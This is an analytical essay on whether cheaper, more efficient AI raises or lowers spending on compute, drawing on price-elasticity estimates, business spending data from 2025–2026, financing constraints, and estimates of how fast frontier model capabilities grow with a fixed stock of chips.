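Suppose a service sells a million queries a day at 10 cents each, so its customers spend $100,000 a day. The service then halves its price. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.3, use rises to 2.46 million queries a day and spending rises to $123,000. If ε is 0.6, use rises to 1.52 million and spending falls to $76,000. If ε is 1, use doubles and spending stays the same.

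If the service halved its price because each query now takes half the compute, its chip use changes in the same proportion as its revenue, rising 23% or falling 24%. If it halved its price by accepting a lower profit, it needs 2.46 or 1.52 times as many chips, and in the second case it has less revenue to pay for them.

### How strongly customers respond

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Several sellers often run the same open-weight model at different prices, so the comparison holds the model's quality constant. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens, just above the 1% at which spending would stay the same. But some of those customers had only switched sellers, which doesn't add to total use, and OpenRouter's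 own software picks sellers partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market as a whole responds much less, and that their results count against a Jevons paradox in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated an elasticity of 0.78 for groups of similar models. The estimate rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market, so the assumed market size alone determined whether it was below 1, where price cuts lower spending, or above 1, where they raise it.

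Usage responded much more strongly to a discount in the summer of 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, sold on its platform at 60% and 90% below their original prices for most of 19 days. Terra's daily tokens rose 5.6-fold and Luna's 13.8-fold, while those of Sol, which had no discount, rose 1.1-fold. Spending would therefore have more than doubled on Terra and risen by about 40% on Luna.

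Much of this could be customers changing suppliers. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other laboratories. Part of the discount was available only through OpenRouter, so some buyers may have switched from buying directly from OpenAI. Most rivals still sold more tokens than before, so some of the use may have been new, but the figures don't show how much.

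### The case for higher spending

In an essay after the release of R1, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would probably raise spending on AI compute, even as a share of the economy. The argument doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox. Most studies of modern energy use find that the rebound in demand is too weak to raise total consumption, and the effect varies by market. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money.

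The argument that efficiency raises spending rests instead on AI's own history and two mechanisms. Over the past decade, the compute needed for a given result fell quickly, yet spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. First, a better method makes a large training run more attractive because the same compute produces a better model. This applies only to methods that still help at the largest scale. The author thinks V3's compressed attention and its way of balancing work between experts still help at that scale, whereas distillation mostly gives more developers access to existing capabilities.

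The other mechanism is that cheaper and better AI can do work that people do now, so employers move money from wages to AI. American workers receive about 60% of national income, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6% of it. Hardware spending could therefore grow about a hundredfold if AI could do everybody's job.

The argument fails if AI is already close to a finished product. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the American economy in 2000. That share shrank after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. If nearly everyone had a good enough chatbot and nothing more valuable was on the way, halving the compute needed would mostly just halve spending. The author expects AI agents to prevent this, but the forecast of continued growth to 2030 holds only "if investors are willing to fund" the infrastructure.

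### What customers did after R1

Investors at first expected efficiency to reduce spending. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in January 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). The fall was part of what Mint (2026) calls a $1 trillion panic, set off by DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use, was occurring again.

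For about eighteen months he seemed to be right. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, reports in *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. The big cloud companies also kept raising their capital spending.

The pattern became less clear in the second half of 2026. Token spending on Ramp rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September, even though businesses kept using more tokens, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that the Jevons paradox had broken, though he added that this might be temporary. He thinks models are now good enough for much ordinary office work, such as accounting, so smarter models add little.

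Spending in October was 1.65% above September's while the average token price fell 21%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If both changes cover the same month, businesses used about 29% more tokens. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.07 if the lower price caused the whole increase, and less if use was growing anyway. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves spending unchanged, so October's figures are close to the point where efficiency neither lowers spending nor raises it. UA.News reports that spending rose 8.9% from 23 September to 23 October, so the apparent strength of the recovery depends on the dates compared.

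Some customers cut their bills sharply. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek and now pays about 10% of what it used to, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026). TinyFish, which builds tools for AI agents, cut its inference costs by 90% by replacing frontier models with cheaper ones, some of them Chinese.

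Most businesses on Ramp made a smaller change, switching to cheaper models from the same American companies. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, as some employers made a mid-priced model the default. Only 6.4% of businesses paying for AI used the platforms through which Ramp tracks open-source models. Other companies capped spending directly. Apple cut its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200 and plans to lower it to $100, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*.

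The largest customers matter most, because 1% of companies account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Ramp first estimated that these companies' spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, but warned that the group was small and many engineers were on holiday. By October, it estimated that September spending was only 3.1% below July's peak. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew for *A survival guide for your AI bills* that companies still buy the best models, which have become much cheaper. The investor Tunguz argues in *The Substitution Wave in AI* (2026) that companies that switch to cheaper models spend the savings on more tokens.

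A larger rebound would probably need agents that work without people starting each task. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such agents by comparing use across the week, since they can run on Sundays as easily as on weekdays. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Most use still seems to depend on employees being at work.

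### Growth after a price cut

Mint attributes 2025's spending to the Jevons paradox, but rising spending after an efficiency gain doesn't show that the gain caused it. Suppose the price of a token halves and use triples over a year, so spending rises by half. If better models alone would have doubled use at the old price, spending would have doubled without the price cut. The price cut therefore made spending a quarter lower than it would have been, and the price elasticity of demand is about 0.6.

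Several other things changed after R1. Models became more capable, and investors supplied money readily. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* that some employers encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, and that Meta ran an internal competition for it. Epoch AI's historical evidence refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending but, like the evidence from R1, it can't show how much companies would have spent without them.

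Two months of flat spending don't prove the opposite either, because summer holidays and new budget limits could be hiding a rebound that takes years to develop. Price cuts also have different causes. OpenAI said it had cut the price of Luna by about 80% after making its serving systems more efficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Kharazian, however, attributes the slowdown in spending mostly to competition between the big laboratories. To the extent that the laboratories are cutting prices by giving up profit, customers' extra tokens need more chips without bringing in more money to buy them.

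### Small users and the largest spender

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who benefits when training gets cheaper. In their model, each improvement in chips or methods has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
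- The performance effect is that a given budget reaches a higher performance. The largest spender therefore usually gets to each new capability first.

If a capability would cost $2 billion to train today and that cost falls tenfold a year, a developer who can spend $1 billion on a training run reaches it in under four months, one who can spend $100 million after about 16 months, and one who can spend $1 million after three years and four months. By the time the second developer reaches it, the first developer's $1 billion buys a training run that would have cost $20 billion at the start.

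Efficiency alone therefore doesn't remove the leader's advantage. Followers catch up only where extra performance stops being useful, as it did in reading handwritten digits, or where leaders release their models. Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else and kept some methods secret, which widens the gap.

The basic model holds every developer's budget constant, so it describes a capital shortage better than it describes the boom. The best AI models still improve under this assumption, but only because Pilz and colleagues also assume that efficiency keeps rising. Proponents of the dependence view dispute that second assumption.

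### When lenders refuse

A rebound requires more chips, and someone has to finance them before customers' payments come in. Suppose the service with an elasticity of 1.3 was already using all its chips when better software halved the compute per query. At 5 cents a query, customers would want 2.46 million queries a day, but the chips could answer only 2 million. If lenders won't finance the 23% more chips needed to meet that demand, the service can charge about 5.9 cents, at which customers want 2 million queries, and take in $117,000 a day. The efficiency gain then raises profit instead of chip purchases, even though demand is as elastic as before.

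The service could use the extra $17,000 a day to repay debt or to buy chips gradually. A profitable laboratory could finance a slow rebound this way, but one with large losses would have more trouble. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and it has struggled to close a funding round already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Freedom Bunker cites. For such a company, the safest use of an efficiency gain may be to shrink the loss.

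Some of the customers depend on investors too. The median start-up backed by venture capital spends $76 a month per employee on AI, while the median firm owned by private-equity funds, which usually buy established businesses, spends $7. If venture funds became cautious, start-ups would have less to spend, whatever the price of AI, and would be more likely to use cheaper models.

Efficiency could also make lenders more willing to lend. Epoch AI suggests that better algorithms might produce the breakthroughs that laboratories need to get more funding. That seems more plausible for methods that improve the best models than for methods that only make existing models cheaper.

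Total spending can't tell these situations apart, because it might stay flat either when money is short or when customers have had enough. Other evidence would be more useful:

| What to look at | Efficiency pays for expansion | Money is short | Customers want no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips after the gain | Laboratories rent more | Existing chips stay full and customers wait | Some chips sit idle |
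| Token prices | Fall about as fast as costs | Fall more slowly than costs | Fall at least as fast as costs |
| Customers who switch to a cheaper model | Spend the savings on more tokens | Want more than they can get | Keep the savings |

There are signs of all three in late 2026. Laboratories are still adding chips, Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, and some businesses are keeping their savings. Outsiders rarely know a laboratory's costs, so the second row is the hardest to check.

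The best test would compare laboratories that adopt the same published method, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, but have different access to money. If the well-funded laboratories used it to serve more customers or train larger models while the others cut their bills, a lack of money would probably explain the cuts. If both groups cut their bills, weak demand would be the more likely explanation.

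## What a laboratory with a fixed budget could still gain

A laboratory that lenders turn away still has the chips it already uses and can add more out of its revenue. Its total stock can grow for several years while its spending on chips stays flat, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. How much the stock grows depends on how fast purchases were rising before they levelled off.

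### The chips already bought

Suppose a company has doubled its compute purchases every year. If it bought 100 units in the latest year, it bought 50 the year before, 25 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 200, twice the latest year's purchases. Buying another 100 units next year would increase its stock by 50%, buying 50 would increase it by 25%, and buying none would leave it unchanged.

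If a company buys the same amount of compute each year, its total grows by 50%, then 33%, then 25%. After three years it has 2.5 times the compute it started with, compared with eight times for a company that kept doubling its purchases.

If purchases of compute grow g-fold every year, the total stock is g ÷ (g − 1) times the latest year's purchases. Epoch AI's newest estimate is that the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, holding purchases flat would add 60% to the stock in the next year. OpenAI's fleet grew faster, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later, according to Epoch AI. Adding the same amount again would have increased it by 78%.

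This arithmetic assumes that chips are never retired and that a dollar always buys the same amount of compute. Chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. If they last four, the stock grows by 47% in the first year with flat purchases and shrinks by 7% with none. Without purchases, the losses speed up because the chips that wear out later come from years of larger purchases, and only 53% of the stock is left after three years. Compute per dollar, however, has risen about 30% a year, so with no retirements the same money would buy 130 units next year and the stock would grow by 65%.

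The arithmetic applies better to a company that owns its chips than to one that rents them. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so its yearly bill pays for its whole fleet, not just new chips. If the bill stops growing, OpenAI keeps roughly the chips it has. A fixed budget at OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore closer to an owner buying no chips than to an owner buying the same amount each year. Better chips would help when old contracts expire, but the price of a chip-hour also changes. It rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

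### Adding the gains without counting any twice

The other gains multiply the useful compute a laboratory gets from its existing chips. Suppose it raises utilisation from 45% to 60% and keeps dividing its compute between training, research and customers as before. This gives it a one-time gain of a third in compute. Software progress could then be slow or fast.

The slow case uses the older estimate that software improves threefold a year, and assumes that this pace depends on compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, with λ and β both set to 1, the amount software improves each year is proportional to the number of chips available for experiments. Threefold growth starts at a rate of about 1.1 times the initial level per year, since ln 3 is about 1.1. With a fixed number of chips, that rate stays constant, so the gain after a year is 1 + 1.1, or 2.1-fold. If chip purchases stay flat,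 the laboratory has on average 1.25 times its starting chips during the year, and the gain is 1 + 1.1 × 1.25, or 2.4-fold. The fast case uses the sixfold estimate and assumes that a shortage of chips doesn't slow progress.

| Purchases next year | Chip stock | After the utilisation gain | With slow software progress too | With fast software progress too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as this year | 1.5× | 2.0× | 4.7× | 12× |
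| Half | 1.25× | 1.7× | 3.7× | 10× |
| None | 1× | 1.3× | 2.8× | 8× |

The rate of software progress matters most. Moving from the slow case to the fast one multiplies the result by 2.5 to 2.9, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for moving from no purchases to flat purchases and 1.33 for better utilisation. The fast case could be too low, since Ho and colleagues estimate ninefold progress a year when they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. At that rate, the last column would run from 12 to 18.

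The table has no separate columns for RL, better data, distillation or longer reasoning because the benchmark scores used to estimate the sixfold rate already reflect much of their gains. Any extra compute these methods use must come from the chips in the first column.

The software rate includes only part of the gain from distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because a distilled model's ability also depends on the compute spent on its teacher, but some of the remaining models probably learned from text generated by other models. Multiplying the last column by another factor of three for distillation would therefore count some of the gain twice. A leading laboratory would also have to train the teacher on the same chips.

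Some past gains in utilisation are probably already included in the measured rate of software progress. Outsiders often estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, which is 30% in Epoch AI's worked example. If the laboratory achieved 40%, the estimate would miss a quarter of the compute, and the software would seem more efficient than it was.

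A laboratory could also make its final training run larger by running fewer experiments, an option the table omits. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that this would let leading laboratories keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. If final runs take about a twentieth of a laboratory's compute and other research takes 45%, quadrupling the final run would cut the compute for other research by about a third. The laboratory would get a better model soon but, if software progress depends on experiments, would develop fewer new methods later.

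### From compute to better models

Twelve times the effective compute doesn't make a model twelve times better. The Epoch AI index uses a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale, and 20 points on it correspond to about 0.84 units on theirs. Combining this with their average slope gives a rough conversion:

**index points gained ≈ 4 × ln(growth in effective compute)**

Extending the table by two more years, with the utilisation gain only in the first, gives these yearly gains in index points:

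| Case | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat purchases, fast software | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Flat purchases, slow software | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| No purchases, fast software | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| No purchases, slow software | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would improve at between a quarter and three-fifths of that pace in the first year. The two software cases are far apart in the second year, with gains of two points in one and seven in the other, so that year would provide much more evidence about the dependence view than the first.

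A gain of four points would nearly double METR's time horizon, according to a fit that Ho and colleagues call fairly speculative. Under the same fit, ten points would raise it almost fivefold, and 14 points almost ninefold.

Over longer periods, a one-time gain matters much less than a change in the yearly rate of progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculated that halving every model's time horizon would delay the point at which models can complete month-long tasks by only 0.6 years, while doubling the horizon's doubling time would delay it by a further 4.8 years. Better utilisation is similar to a one-time change in the horizon, while slower software progress is similar to a longer doubling time.

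The conversion roughly matches recent history. If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold in a year, as OpenAI's has, and software improves sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold and the model gains about 13 points. With threefold software progress it would gain 10. Recent history fits the sixfold rate slightly better, but this agreement is partly built in, because Ho and colleagues derived that rate from the same kind of scores using the same slope.

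The slope may not hold, because each further increase in compute might help less than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues included this possibility in their forecast under OpenAI's projected spending, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI has already built a better model, probably with less training compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on the index, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 150. By the conversion above, this gain of 12 points in just over five months is equivalent to about a 22-fold increase in effective compute, far more than even the fast case allows in a year.

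Measuring from GPT-4.5 overstates the progress, though, because it wasn't the best model when it came out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. From o1 to GPT-5, the frontier gained about seven points in under eight months, slightly below its usual pace.

RL also still used little compute. Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New RL methods then cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now took $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Laboratories were increasing this kind of post-training about tenfold every four months, a pace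 Epoch AI expected to last not much more than another year.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 and got a better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experiments and training data. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered it "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

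None of these reasons is a shortage of money. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while in Epoch AI's illustration the new methods save $180 million on the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI may have found the saving only because it could afford so many experiments, as the dependence view would predict. Still, GPT-5 shows that not every advance at the frontier requires a larger final run.

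### Capability against spending

The frontier didn't slow down after GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. That is 16 points in 13 months. But the compute behind these models was growing very fast:

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | Highest index score so far |
|---|---|---|
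| 2023 | 103,000 | 126 (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 143 (o1) |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in those two years. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly compute bill between the first and second quarters. In 2025 Epoch AI expected growth to slow soon, because each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build data centres and chip factories. OpenAI's compute growth had not slowed by the autumn of 2026.

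Researchers are also using more compute themselves. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up from about 8 index points a year to about 15 after April 2024. Over much the same period, growth in new AI computing capacity worldwide slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. RL probably made up for some of the slower growth in chips, but the slowdown barely reached the leading laboratories because they were taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

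The highest scores also partly reflect inference scaling. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that use more compute on each answer, and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 these scored two to three points higher than the ordinary versions. That difference equals two or three months of recent progress.

### Three speeds of progress

Laboratories behind the frontier can improve faster than the leaders. Moonshot gained almost 17 points in a year, from 140.6 with Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 157.3 with Kimi K3. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 became the first Chinese model on the index to beat GPT-5, eight months after GPT-5's release. Stronger models already existed in both cases, so a shortage of capital at the leading laboratories would not immediately stop this kind of progress.

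Progress at the frontier on a fixed stock of chips is much harder to estimate, because no leading laboratory has tried it in recent years. The estimates above give four to eight index points in the first year and one to seven in later years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes the middle position that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown. A laboratory short of money might not be able to make that investment either.

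The recent pace of about 14 points a year comes from laboratories that have had both new methods and rapidly growing compute. That pace could slow even without a financing squeeze. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years their compute can grow faster than the total as they take a larger share. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for compute to keep growing fourfold a year from then on, capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.
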